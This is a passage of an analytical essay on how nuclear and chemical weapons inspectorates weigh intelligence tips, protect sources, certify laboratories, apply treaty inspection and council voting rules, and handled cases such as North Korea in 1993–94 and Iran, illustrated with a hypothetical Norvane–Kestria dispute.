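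Analysts next need to judge whether a document is genuine and, separately, whether its claims are true, since a genuine letter may contain a false claim and a forged one may describe a real programme. They can compare names, dates, letterheads and technical terms with those in documents they know to be authentic, which is how the IAEA exposed forged papers about uranium from Niger before the Iraq war. They should also ask for complete files instead of extracts, and ask who obtained each file, from whom, and who has handled it since.

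They must also check whether apparently separate reports have a common origin. Norvane's material raised the probability of a Kestrian programme from 30 to 63 per cent. If an allied service then told the agency that it had reached the same conclusion from an independent and equally reliable source, the probability would rise to 87 per cent. If the ally had only read Norvane's report, the probability should stay at 63 per cent. An analyst who does not know where the ally got its information cannot tell which figure to use, so suppliers have good reason to tell the agency more about their sources than they tell anyone else.

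The analysts then compare the tip with the rest of the agency's file on Kestria. Such files may also contain intelligence from other countries (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). The analysts learn most by checking things that the tip implies but does not mention. If the hall contains centrifuges, it should need cooling and ventilation, and somebody should have delivered suitable equipment. Finding those deliveries in trade records that Norvane had not seen would give the tip real support. Another picture of the same power line would add none, because the line is part of what made Norvane suspicious.

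Finally, the agency has to decide whether to question Kestria, and how. If it asks about a room that only twelve people have entered, Kestria's security service will know where to look for the informant. The agency can ask instead about something visible from space, or include the hall in a request for information about five industrial sites. That protects the engineer but creates extra work and may irritate Kestria somewhat. The agency also has to decide when to ask, because asking early gives Kestria time to clean up and waiting gives it time to build.

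Rauf and Kelley warn that the agency must not become a "feedback loop" through which intelligence services learn whether their information was right. Some feedback is unavoidable, because Norvane will read the published conclusions. But inspectors should not privately tell Norvane which of its sources were most accurate about the tunnels. Iraq's complaints that American intelligence had exploited United Nations inspections in the 1990s showed how much damage such a connection can do.

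### What the accused is allowed to see

Kestria may never see the evidence that led to its inspection. According to Rauf and Kelley, the IAEA has no established process for sharing intelligence with the accused state or the Board. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, adds that Iran never saw in full the documents at the centre of its case. Withholding evidence is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because the accused state is sometimes best placed to spot a forgery. For example, Kestria's officials may be the only people who know that the ministry named on a letter had changed its name a year before the letter's date.

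In 2014, Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's representative at the agency, proposed that the agency's staff disclose the origin of any information they used but had not collected through inspections, and be ready to defend it in open discussion at the Board. Rauf and Kelley suggested borrowing a procedure from the OPCW and the organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in which an accusing government presents its allegation and evidence to an executive council and the accused government can answer. A government that has to present its own accusation risks its reputation if it invents the charge.

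In the earlier example of the disclosure dilemma, Norvane would lose 10 and gain 4 by disclosing its intelligence. If disclosure were required, it would therefore say nothing. Such a rule would lead to fewer false accusations, but also fewer true ones. Fear of exposing sources is one possible reason that no OPCW member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

Publicity can work when the accused has little chance to adapt. In 1991, leaks revealed American intelligence about the Es Salam reactor, which Algeria was building with Chinese help. According to History News Network, Washington pressed Algeria to open the site to inspectors, and the dispute subsided when Algeria said it was willing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and cooperate with the IAEA. Computer files or a workshop with a few centrifuges would be much easier to relocate than a reactor, which is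 difficult to hide or move once people are looking at it.

As a compromise, a small panel of experts from several countries could examine the original material on behalf of the Board. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but perhaps not by too much. If the agency's own leak risk is 20 per cent and each reader adds an independent risk of 2 per cent, ten readers raise the total to about 35 per cent, still below the 40 per cent that Norvane could tolerate if the agency were certain to be believed. Fifteen readers would raise it to about 41 per cent, and Norvane would stay silent. Kestria should also receive the substance of the charge, in enough detail to answer it, even if only the panel can see who made it.

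The best answer to the objection, where possible, is to use the tip only to decide where to look. The agency then publishes the evidence its own inspectors find, and Kestria can contest that evidence without knowing anything about the engineer. Leaving the tip out of the published case weakens it surprisingly little. Suppose, as before, that inspectors detect 70 per cent of real programmes and wrongly report a programme in 5 per cent of innocent states. A positive result would raise the probability of a programme from 30 to 86 per cent on its own, and to 96 per cent together with Norvane's material. A government that has never seen the secret file could therefore still find the case persuasive. The method fails if the inspectors cannot get in, or if the question concerns past research that has left only documents.

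### Making a laboratory result hard to dispute

When the public case rests on samples, the accused state has a strong reason to discredit the laboratory. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this in its rules for samples analysed off-site. The inspected state may keep a portion of every sample or take a duplicate. At least two OPCW-designated laboratories must analyse the material, and OPCW staff must account for the samples and take back any unused portions.

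Laboratories qualify through proficiency tests, which the OPCW normally holds twice a year. Each laboratory receives samples containing undisclosed chemicals and has 15 days to report what they are. It must support each identification with at least two analytical techniques. To gain designation, it needs at least two A grades and one B in three successive tests. If it reports a relevant chemical that was not in the sample, it fails that test.

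The two-laboratory rule guards well against ordinary mistakes. Suppose each laboratory wrongly reports a forbidden chemical in 1 per cent of clean samples. Out of 10,000 clean samples, one laboratory would produce about 100 false alarms, while two laboratories that make their mistakes independently would both report the chemical in only about one. The rule also makes it easier to miss a chemical that is present. If each laboratory detects the chemical in 90 per cent of the samples that contain it, both will detect it in only 81 per cent. When the laboratories disagree, the inspectorate should report the disagreement and order further tests, since a single negative result does not show that the sample was clean.

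To be independent, laboratories should be separate and also work blind, using coded samples that do not reveal the country of origin or what the other laboratory has found. A chemist who knows that a sample comes from a notorious suspect may keep looking until they find something. Including unmarked blanks and samples with known contents also helps. If a laboratory reports a nerve agent in a blank, the inspectorate learns about the error before it accuses anyone.

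None of this protects against a mistake made before the inspectors divide the sample. If someone has already contaminated 50 of the 10,000 clean samples, both laboratories will correctly find the contamination, and the number of false alarms will rise from 1 to about 51. Nearly all the remaining risk then lies in the chain of custody, the record of who took each sample, sealed it, carried it and opened it. The duplicate that the inspected state keeps helps expose a later swap or spill, but it does not help if the inspector arrived with contaminated gloves.

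In 2015, the IAEA faced a dispute over the custody of samples from Parchin, an Iranian military site where it suspected past experiments with explosives. Iranian technicians took the samples while the agency monitored them remotely, and its director general said that it could confirm the integrity of the process. Critics in The Algemeiner's *Israeli Intelligence Trove Reveals Shortcomings of Iran Nuclear Inspections by IAEA* (2018) objected that this departed from normal sampling procedures, that the agency had access to only one building, and that the samples contained some uranium particles. Remote monitoring can show that a technician wiped the agreed wall and sealed the cloth in the right bag, but it is a poor substitute for an inspector on site, who might notice fresh paint and decide to sample the drain as well. The Parchin samples were therefore better evidence about the surfaces wiped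 than about what had happened in the building.

### Who pays, and how much proof is enough

The credibility of a careful result also depends on who employs the people who produced it. Carnegie and Carson note that international organisations pay close attention to their staff's nationalities, and that a record of rejecting faulty information reassures members. An inspectorate that has publicly dismissed one of Norvane's claims will therefore be easier to believe when it confirms another.

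Money creates a similar problem, because the United States is both the IAEA's main supplier of intelligence and the largest contributor to its budget. Findlay, in *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog*, considers financing the agency through an endowment, a contingency fund or fees for service instead. An endowment would protect it from annual threats to cut its budget, but at a return of 3 per cent, members would have to put up more than 3 billion euros to provide 100 million a year. A contingency fund is more modest and would be especially useful in a case like Kestria's, because the agency could send an urgent mission without asking the accuser to pay for it. Fees would give the agency a steadier income, but might make it depend more on the states it inspects.

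Inspectors also need to say in advance how much proof they require. The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria asked whether there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used toxic chemicals as weapons, so readers could see that it was not claiming certainty. Different decisions can reasonably require different standards. Norvane's 63 per cent is plenty for asking Kestria a question, but too little for declaring it in violation. If the Board required 90 per cent to declare a violation, the inspectors' samples alone, at 86, would fall just short, and the outcome would depend on the secret material. The Board would then need to know how much of the conclusion rested on that material.

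In 2008 the IAEA was far from any such threshold on Iran. The United States had given it a collection of documents, the "alleged studies", that appeared to describe work on a nuclear weapon. Commentary's *Be Afraid* reports that the agency considered some of the detonator work consistent only with a nuclear weapon. The agency also stated that it lacked the information to conclude "whether the allegations are groundless or the data fabricated". Both statements can be true, because a forger can describe a weapon accurately. Bellona, an environmental foundation, reported that agency officials also said that year that a further document appeared authentic, but did not explain why. Without an explanation, a sceptical government could not evaluate their judgement.

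The agency's own staff disagreed about the documents. The journalist Gareth Porter reported in Common Dreams (2009) that two departments were fighting over whether to say openly that the agency could not confirm the documents were authentic. Porter also claimed that someone had fraudulently altered a key document, but many officials and analysts reject his view of the case. Rauf had worked on the agency's external relations side, where Porter said much of the opposition came from, so Rauf's criticism reflects both an insider's knowledge and an insider's bias. Jenkins finds the doubts reasonable because several governments had motives to fabricate evidence, but he concedes that there is no proof that any of the material was false.

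*Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) argues that specialists had spent a decade quietly changing how the agency's safeguards worked without explaining the changes to its member states. This criticism applies regardless of who was right about the documents. A government that does not know how the agency tests a tip cannot tell whether the agency judged it carefully or credulously.

By then the case had gone on for years without an agreed way to end it. The 2013 interim nuclear deal asked the IAEA to verify Iran's nuclear commitments, but the Carnegie Endowment (2014) pointed out that the deal did not explain how the agency and the negotiating governments would resolve the questions about the past. If every answer leads only to another question, a suspect state such as Kestria gains little by cooperating, and it cannot rely on the inspectors' promise to clear it if it is innocent.

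The IAEA reported in December 2015 that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and some activities afterwards, but had not progressed beyond studies and the acquisition of certain skills. Its Board then closed the matter, although the report had confirmed part of what the disputed documents alleged. People who distrusted the documents could still object that the agency had depended on secret material. Others distrusted Iran and said the agency had settled for too little. They felt vindicated in 2018, when Israel revealed documents it had taken from Tehran. FDD (2019), a Washington institute that opposed the nuclear deal, argued that the agency had set a precedent in earlier years by responding promptly to new information of this kind. The agency should reopen a closed case if strong new evidence appears, but it would have to authenticate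 the new documents as carefully as the old ones, because they too came from a government with an interest in the outcome.

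## Which treaty rules allow a finding to lead to an inspection?

Even when inspectors are satisfied that a document is genuine, their right to enter a building has to come from a treaty or from the Security Council, which wrote separate rules for Iraq. Five treaty procedures could allow a finding to lead to an inspection. Two are IAEA procedures, and the other three come from the Chemical Weapons Convention; the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions; and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans germ and toxin weapons.

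| Procedure | Who may ask | What the request may rest on | Who can block it | How fast access must follow | What the host may shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The agency | Its judgement that the state's information is inadequate | The host, by withholding agreement | No fixed deadline; consultations start at once | No specific list; the agency must keep the secrets it learns |
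| Complementary access (additional protocol) | The agency | A question about the state's declarations, or a need for samples | Nobody, but the host may offer a substitute at some places | 24 hours' notice, or 2 hours at a site inspectors are already visiting | Commercial secrets, safety and security details, weapons know-how |
| Chemical challenge inspection | Any member | "All appropriate information" | Three quarters of the Executive Council, within 12 hours | 12 hours' notice, then up to 108 hours from arrival to access | Sensitive installations and data unrelated to the convention |
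| Test-ban on-site inspection | Any member | Monitoring-network data or national technical means | The Executive Council, unless 30 of 51 members approve | Vote within 96 hours, arrival within six days | National security interests and unrelated secrets |
| Biological weapons complaint | Any member that "finds" a breach | "All possible evidence" | Any permanent member of the Security Council, or a lack of nine votes | None | No rule |

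The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, because several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Nobody has therefore tested its inspection rules on a real accusation.

### When the inspectors ask

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, the model text for safeguards agreements, allows a special inspection if the state has reported an unusual loss of material or if the agency finds the available information "not adequate". The text does not mention intelligence. A tip matters indirectly, by giving the agency grounds to doubt that Kestria has declared everything. The IAEA (2013) considers itself obliged to check whether the declaration is complete.

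The next step is the weak one, because the agency and the state must consult "forthwith" but the agency gets access to additional places only "in agreement with the State". If Kestria disagrees, either side can take the dispute to three arbitrators. Each side has 30 days to name one, and those two have another 30 to choose a chairman, so two months could pass before the tribunal exists. A state with highly enriched uranium would need far less time than that to finish its bomb components.

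If the Board of Governors decides that an action is "essential and urgent", it can call on Kestria to take it without delay, even while arbitration is under way. If Kestria still refuses, the Board can find that the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone missing, and report this to the Security Council. Under IAEA rules, Kestria cannot appeal that finding to the arbitrators, but the Board cannot force Kestria to admit inspectors. A request for a special inspection therefore ends in the state's consent or in a referral to the Security Council, as happened with North Korea in 1993.

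According to the IAEA, experience in Iraq and North Korea persuaded governments that the agency needed more legal authority. Its Board approved the model additional protocol in May 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the issues governments argued over in 1996 and 1997. The main change for a case like Kestria's is that a state that accepts the protocol agrees to access in advance. The agency must normally let the state answer its question first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. It then gives written notice and its reasons, and does not need a council vote.

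This is the quickest of the five procedures, but it limits what inspectors may do. At a place that a state has never declared, such as the hall in the hillside, they must first take environmental samples, and may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples leave the question open. The procedure works well for checking a finding that the hall contains centrifuges, because centrifuges shed particles that the samples can pick up, but not for checking a finding that it contains a design office.

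### When a government asks

Suppose Norvane suspected that the hall held nerve agent instead of centrifuges. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, it could request an inspection of any location in Kestria, declared or not. It would have to supply the information behind its concern, which could include the engineer's account. But the OPCW's Director-General forwards the request to Kestria before the inspectors arrive, so Norvane would face the disclosure dilemma again and would probably leave out the engineer's account.

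Kestria may not turn the team away, but it can slow the inspection. It may take up to 108 hours after the team lands to open the site, or five days in total with the minimum notice. The inspectors then have up to 84 hours. During the visit, Kestria may cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. The final report, which goes to every other member, must assess how much access Kestria gave.

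The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* has narrower rules for evidence. A request for an inspection must be based on data from the treaty's worldwide sensor network, technical information a state gathered through national technical means, or both. The network detects vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive material in the atmosphere. An engineer's statement that he helped set off a bomb is therefore not enough to start the process. After a request is made, though, any member can send the council further information about the event, and the treaty does not limit this to sensor readings.

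Inspections start more slowly under the test-ban treaty than under the chemical weapons treaty. The suspected state has 72 hours to explain itself, and the inspection team may take six days to arrive. Less evidence is lost in that time than would be in a chemical case. Radioactive xenon from an underground explosion halves roughly every five days, and radioactive argon every five weeks, whereas a factory can rinse out a reaction vessel overnight.

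Penalties for a baseless request are also heavier under the test-ban treaty than under the chemical weapons treaty. The test-ban council could make the accuser pay for the preparations, or suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. The chemical weapons council only considers whether the accuser should bear some of the cost.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Article VI, as the United Nations (2004) quotes it, lets a member complain to the Security Council if it "finds" another in breach. Norvane, with an estimate of 63 per cent, would therefore have to claim that it had found a violation to get the inquiry that might establish one. The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* points out that the article gives no guidance on the kind of investigation the Security Council may start, and that members have never worked out the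 procedures.

In October 2022, Russia asked for an investigation of "military biological activities in Ukraine", a request that Lentzos calls unprecedented (*Biological weapon allegations*). Zanders writes that Russia based part of its case on documents supposedly recovered from captured Ukrainian laboratories (*The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, 2023). The UN Security Council rejected the proposal on 2 November, with only Russia and China voting for it, three members voting against and ten abstaining (*Threats to international peace and security*, 2022).

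The Council stopped a weak accusation, but that is little evidence of how it would treat a strong one. Russia could have vetoed an investigation of itself even if a member had presented excellent evidence.

### How a divided council decides

An inspection request under the chemical weapons treaty goes ahead unless the council stops it, while a request under the test-ban treaty needs the council's approval. For example, suppose a 51-member council considers the same accusation under each rule, with 22 members supporting an inspection, 14 opposing it and 15 abstaining.

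| Rule, scaled to 51 members | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection | 39 against, to stop it | Goes ahead |
| Test-ban on-site inspection | 30 in favour, to approve it | Fails by eight votes |
| IAEA Board demand for action | More in favour than against | Passes, but the host can still refuse |
| Security Council investigation | 31 in favour and no veto | Fails |

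The 15 abstentions determine the outcome, in Norvane's favor under the chemical rule and in Kestria's under the test-ban rule. Abstentions are likely because many governments trade with both countries and would rather not choose between them. To defeat a test-ban request, Kestria only has to persuade 22 members not to vote for it. To defeat a chemical request, it would need 39 members to vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Some delegates would not have instructions from home by then.

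The Executive Council under the Chemical Weapons Convention has 41 members, and stopping an inspection takes the votes of three-quarters of them, or 31. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state may take part in the decision. If both have seats, 31 of the other 39 members must vote against the inspection to stop it, so it goes ahead if nine or more don't.

One reason to make a test-ban inspection harder to start than a chemical one is that it can last 60 days, with an extension of up to 70 more, and cover as much as 1,000 square kilometres. Another is that the council can judge the request against the network's data, which every member can see. In a chemical case, the council may have only the accusing state's claim, and 12 hours would not be enough to examine it.

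Once a test-ban inspection has begun, the voting rule favours continuing it. The inspectors report within 25 days and then carry on unless a majority of all members, 26 of 51, votes to stop them. The 14 opponents could therefore help to prevent an inspection from starting but would be too few to end one. Drilling for radioactive debris, however, needs 26 votes in favour, so Norvane's 22 supporters could not approve it alone.

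A vote improves the choice of inspections only if members respond to the evidence. In the earlier example, 240 of 380 accused states had a real programme. If members simply voted with their allies, and so rejected half the requests regardless of merit, 120 real programmes would escape inspection and 70 innocent states would be spared one. Of the states still inspected, 63 per cent would have a real programme, the same share as among all the accused, so the vote would add delay without improving the selection. The chemical rule is therefore better for accusations that depend on politically contested intelligence, provided that managed access keeps the burden on innocent states low.

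### Quotas between two rivals

The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, gave each side a fixed number of inspection visits a year, which it could use without giving a reason. The two sides had no neutral council to consider their accusations. If each had been able to demand an inspection whenever it was suspicious, every request would have been a public accusation, and the other side would have had to decide whether to accept it.

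New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. In one type, described in the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors chose a missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads as long as the inspectors could still count them.

An inspection quota lets a state act on intelligence without revealing it. If a satellite photographs unusual activity at a missile base, analysts can recommend that base for the next visit, and the host cannot tell whether intelligence prompted the choice. The quota also stops either side from sending inspectors to the same base every week to disrupt its work or study its defences.

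However, these visits covered declared bases. If Norvane and Kestria had such a treaty, its quota would not get inspectors into an undeclared hall in a hillside. Each superpower relied on its own satellites to find such places, so both had an interest in protecting satellites. In their first strategic arms agreements, in 1972, they promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, which included satellites, or impede them by deliberate concealment. A state that blinded a satellite was then in breach even if it had no extra missiles to hide. The Soviet government, which did not yet want foreign inspectors on its bases, could accept this promise. It protected each side's ability to find suspicious sites but gave no right to enter them.

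The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* contains a similar ban on interference, with an exception for protecting sensitive places unrelated to the treaty.

New START's inspections have ended. The United States and Russia had carried out 328 before pausing them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 the United States announced that it intended to resume them, and the next day Russia exempted its facilities from inspection, complaining that travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START* quotes the American finding that Russia had failed to comply with its duty to facilitate inspections. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023.

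New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, the Moscow newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had turned down a Russian offer to keep the treaty's limits and that the two governments were not talking. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports only a pledge of further dialogue. American and Russian inspectors have not counted each other's warheads for more than six years, and the two countries no longer have a treaty that would let them request an inspection.

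An inspection quota depends on reciprocity. When Russia closed its bases to inspectors, the United States could close its own or withhold data, but it could not appeal to a council or send a third party to inspect.

### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule favours an accuser most, yet no member used it in the convention's first 25 years, and there is no sign that any has done so since. The OPCW (2025) reminded its members that the Secretariat cannot initiate any investigation. The Secretariat can only stay prepared, and the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) continues a series of reports that members requested in 2003.

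A hopeful explanation is that the threat of inspection deters violations. It may have discouraged some secret stockpiles, though nobody can count the weapons that governments decided not to make. But it did not deter Syria. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, also accuses Russia of using a nerve agent in Britain in 2018 and riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Russia denies such charges, but its accusers believe them and have still not asked for a challenge inspection.

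A threat that nobody carries out should also weaken over time. In the earlier example, Kestria was deterred only if it expected at least a 29 per cent chance of inspection. If governments had requested inspections with that probability after each of ten serious suspicions, the chance of seeing no requests would be about 3 per cent. A violator that sees none is more likely to conclude that the real probability is close to zero.

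Fear of making a false accusation explains more. Norvane's finding is more likely right than wrong, but in the earlier example inspectors would find something in only 168 of the 380 reported cases, so there is a 56 per cent chance that they would find nothing after Norvane had accused Kestria in front of every member. Kestria would cite the result for years. The formal penalty, a possible bill, is small compared with that embarrassment.

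This fear may also help explain why some governments prefer force, which does not produce a report showing that they were wrong. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, an American-led coalition bombed several Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. The argument is strong for that target, because inspectors could have checked the suspicion about the building before the coalition bombed it. It is weaker for the whole operation, because the coalition also wanted to punish Syria for the attack, which an inspection could not have done.

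Fear of retaliation can also deter a country from requesting a challenge inspection. The lenient voting rule increases this risk, because if one country can send inspectors into another with the support of only a small minority, the other can do the same in return. Countries with large chemical industries or secret military laboratories have the most to lose. American law allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, which suggests that the United States took the possibility of being inspected seriously when it joined. Yet fear of retaliation cannot explain every case in which a country accuses another but doesn't request an inspection. Cuba has accused the United States of violations but has relatively little for inspectors to discover, and Ukraine is already at war with Russia, the country it accuses.

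Most recent cases have probably gone through informal or milder routes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can ask the council to obtain an explanation from another member. The council must forward the request within 24 hours, and the other state has ten days to reply. Britain has used this procedure with Russia. When a state uses chemical weapons abroad, much of the evidence is in the victim's country. Ukraine could investigate on its own territory, and OPCW staff confirmed that the methods in Ukraine's report met their standards. A challenge inspection inside Russia would have added little to the samples from the battlefield.

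The easier alternatives to inspection are poor ways to find out what a suspect keeps in its own buildings. A government can answer letters evasively for years. In the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, from March 2026, Britain was still insisting that Russia "respond comprehensively" to its questions. When the suspicion is hidden production, fear of finding nothing and reluctance to expose sources explain why governments have not requested inspections better than satisfaction with the alternatives does.

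Money may soon be another obstacle. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW is missing a quarter of its annual budget of 83 million euros, largely because the United States has not paid, and may have to pause the destruction of munitions in Syria. The shortage gives a hesitant government another reason to doubt that a team would arrive on time and fully equipped, though it is too recent to explain nearly three decades of disuse.

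Disuse also makes challenge inspections harder to request. Officials and analysts warned in the convention's early years that the procedure would lose credibility if nobody tried it. The first request will now look like an extraordinary charge, even if the government making it only wants to settle a doubt. Two friendly governments could reduce that problem by arranging a real inspection at one of their own plants, or members could adopt a small annual quota of visits that need no accusation.

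## Does a threat of force make states admit inspectors?

A threat of force gives Kestria a reason to open its hall only if opening it makes an attack less likely. Let r be the chance that Norvane attacks if Kestria refuses, and a the chance that it attacks even though Kestria has let the inspectors in. T is the damage an attack would do. Opening the hall costs Kestria c, which includes its secrets and, if it is guilty, its programme. Kestria should admit the inspectors if

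(r − a)T + b + s > c

where b is any benefit on offer and s is what a patron, a stronger state that Kestria depends on, would withdraw after a refusal.

Suppose T is 10, c is 3, and nobody offers Kestria a benefit or pressures it in other ways. A threat that puts r at 50 per cent and a at 10 per cent is enough, because the left side is 4, which exceeds c. Now Norvane moves more bombers to the border and r rises to 80 per cent. If Kestria takes this as a sign that Norvane has already decided to attack, and puts a at 60 per cent, the left side falls to 2, which is less than c, and Kestria keeps the hall shut.

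Real cases are harder to interpret because most combined a threat with a reward or advice from a patron state. North Korea, Iraq and Syria are useful to compare because the combination differed from one episode to the next.

### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month it gave the IAEA an inventory that included a small amount of plutonium. It said it had separated this plutonium in 1990, in a single run, from damaged fuel rods of a small reactor at Nyongbyon. Separation, or reprocessing, means dissolving used reactor fuel and extracting the plutonium from the liquid waste. Plutonium and waste from one run come from the same fuel, so their isotopes should match.

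North Korea's nuclear waste did not match the plutonium it had declared. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993) that the waste pointed to plutonium North Korea had not declared, and the declared plutonium pointed to waste it had not shown. He compared the two to gloves from different pairs. The analysis also suggested several reprocessing runs instead of one, but inspectors could not tell from it whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

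North Korea had supplied this evidence itself. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations published by the American government laboratory PNNL, former inspectors recall that the North Koreans readily agreed to swipe samples before any rule required them. The agency had only just acquired the technique, and the North Koreans did not know how much it could reveal.

The mismatch made the agency more interested in what another government had told it about possible waste sites at Nyongbyon. Waste was the right thing to look for because a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, according to Blix. Eight kilograms, the agency's threshold for a possible bomb, would leave 1,600 cubic metres, nearly two thirds of an Olympic swimming pool.

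In September 1992, North Korea let agency officials briefly visit two sites. They ruled out one because it had nothing to do with nuclear work. At the other, they saw a one-storey building that held military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during the building's construction later revealed a lower storey that had since been hidden by landscaping. Its layout suggested waste disposal. Other pictures from that autumn showed a second apparent waste site being covered with earth, with its road removed and trees planted on top. This second site closely resembled a waste site near Baghdad that the inspectors already knew.

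Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. When that failed, on 9 February 1993 he requested a special inspection of both sites. No IAEA head had used the procedure against an undeclared site before. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that North Korea objected because the sites were military and the agency was relying on information from a third party. The agency replied that a military label did not exempt a site, and that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. It also offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets.

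This was about as good a case as an inspectorate can expect. The agency's own laboratory work gave it the reason to look, and the satellite pictures showed where. Members of the Board saw the pictures in a closed session, called access "essential and urgent" without a vote, and gave North Korea a month to grant it.

North Korea still refused, citing on 10 March Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and the "state of semi-war" it had declared in response. Two days later it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and said it would not reconsider until the United States stopped its nuclear threats. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

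The exercise probably strengthened a refusal that North Korea would have made anyway. Someone had started burying the second site the previous autumn, and by January North Korean officials were already resisting another visit. But if North Korea meant what it said about the exercise, military pressure had made it less willing to admit inspectors.

### The crisis of 1994

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. The country claimed a special status under which it would accept only enough inspection to continue the existing records. In August it told the IAEA that inspectors could come to replace tapes and batteries in the surveillance equipment, according to the agency's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993). By December, Blix was reporting that such limited work no longer gave any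 meaningful assurance, even about the declared plants.

Access then depended on how North Korea's talks with the United States were going. In March 1994 North Korea stopped inspectors from doing some of the work it had agreed to at the reprocessing plant. It later allowed part of this work as "a special exception" because of developments in the talks. The agency objected to access depending on the talks but had no way to prevent it.

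In May, North Korea began unloading the fuel from its reactor without the measures the agency had requested. The fuel was the best remaining record of the reactor's past operation. North Korea said these were the first rods the reactor had ever used. If so, their wear should have matched the reactor's whole life since 1986. Younger rods would have meant that North Korea had removed an earlier batch, and perhaps reprocessed it. The agency wanted to select certain rods and secure them for later measurement. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), the agency offered three ways to do this, but North Korea accepted none of them and kept unloading. By early June, the agency had permanently lost the chance. Inspectors remained at Nyongbyon throughout, but their presence alone did not protect the evidence.

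Sigal writes in *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* that the rods held enough plutonium for five or six bombs, and that the United States nearly went to war. Washington was collecting votes in the Security Council for economic sanctions, but it had good reason to hesitate. Records released by the National Security Archive (2014) show that South Korea's defence minister warned his American counterpart, William Perry, in April that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out". American intelligence considered it more likely than not that North Korea already had a bomb or two.

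On 10 June the IAEA's Board suspended most of its technical aid to North Korea. Three days later North Korea left the agency and announced that the inspectors had nothing more to do in the country. The Washington Examiner's *History lesson* describes how Perry was briefing President Clinton on the war plan for Korea when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang with a possible solution. Clinton had let Carter travel as a private citizen, hoping to give North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, a way to back down without humiliation. History News Network's *The Part of Jimmy Carter’s Legacy Everyone Wants to Forget* says that Carter went far beyond his instructions and called the push for sanctions a serious mistake. After Carter met Kim, North Korea no longer objected to inspectors staying at Nyongbyon, and on 22 June Clinton suspended the threat of sanctions.

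Both the threat and the offer may have helped keep the inspectors in North Korea. North Korea left the agency in response to the Board's penalty, then let the inspectors stay in response to Carter's proposals, which suggests that the offer persuaded it. But Kim might not have been interested in an offer if sanctions had not been close, and Clinton might not have let Carter go without the crisis. It is much clearer that the threat failed to get inspectors into the two waste sites.

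### A freeze in place of the inspection

The deal that followed did not open them either. Under the *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (IAEA, 1994), North Korea would freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant within a month, let the IAEA monitor the freeze, and eventually dismantle the facilities. The United States would arrange for light-water power reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive heavy oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year. The United States would also give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Clinton (1994), in *US President Bill Clinton’s Letter of Assurances*, promised to use the full powers of his office to arrange the reactors and the interim energy.

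North Korea did not have to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its original inventory until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, but it had to do so before the key nuclear parts arrived. The agency had called access to the waste sites urgent in February 1993. By 2002, delays had pushed the expected delivery of those parts to mid-2005. According to an IAEA chronology, the agency expected to need three or four years to check the inventory, and North Korea still refused to discuss a programme of work after 17 rounds of technical talks.

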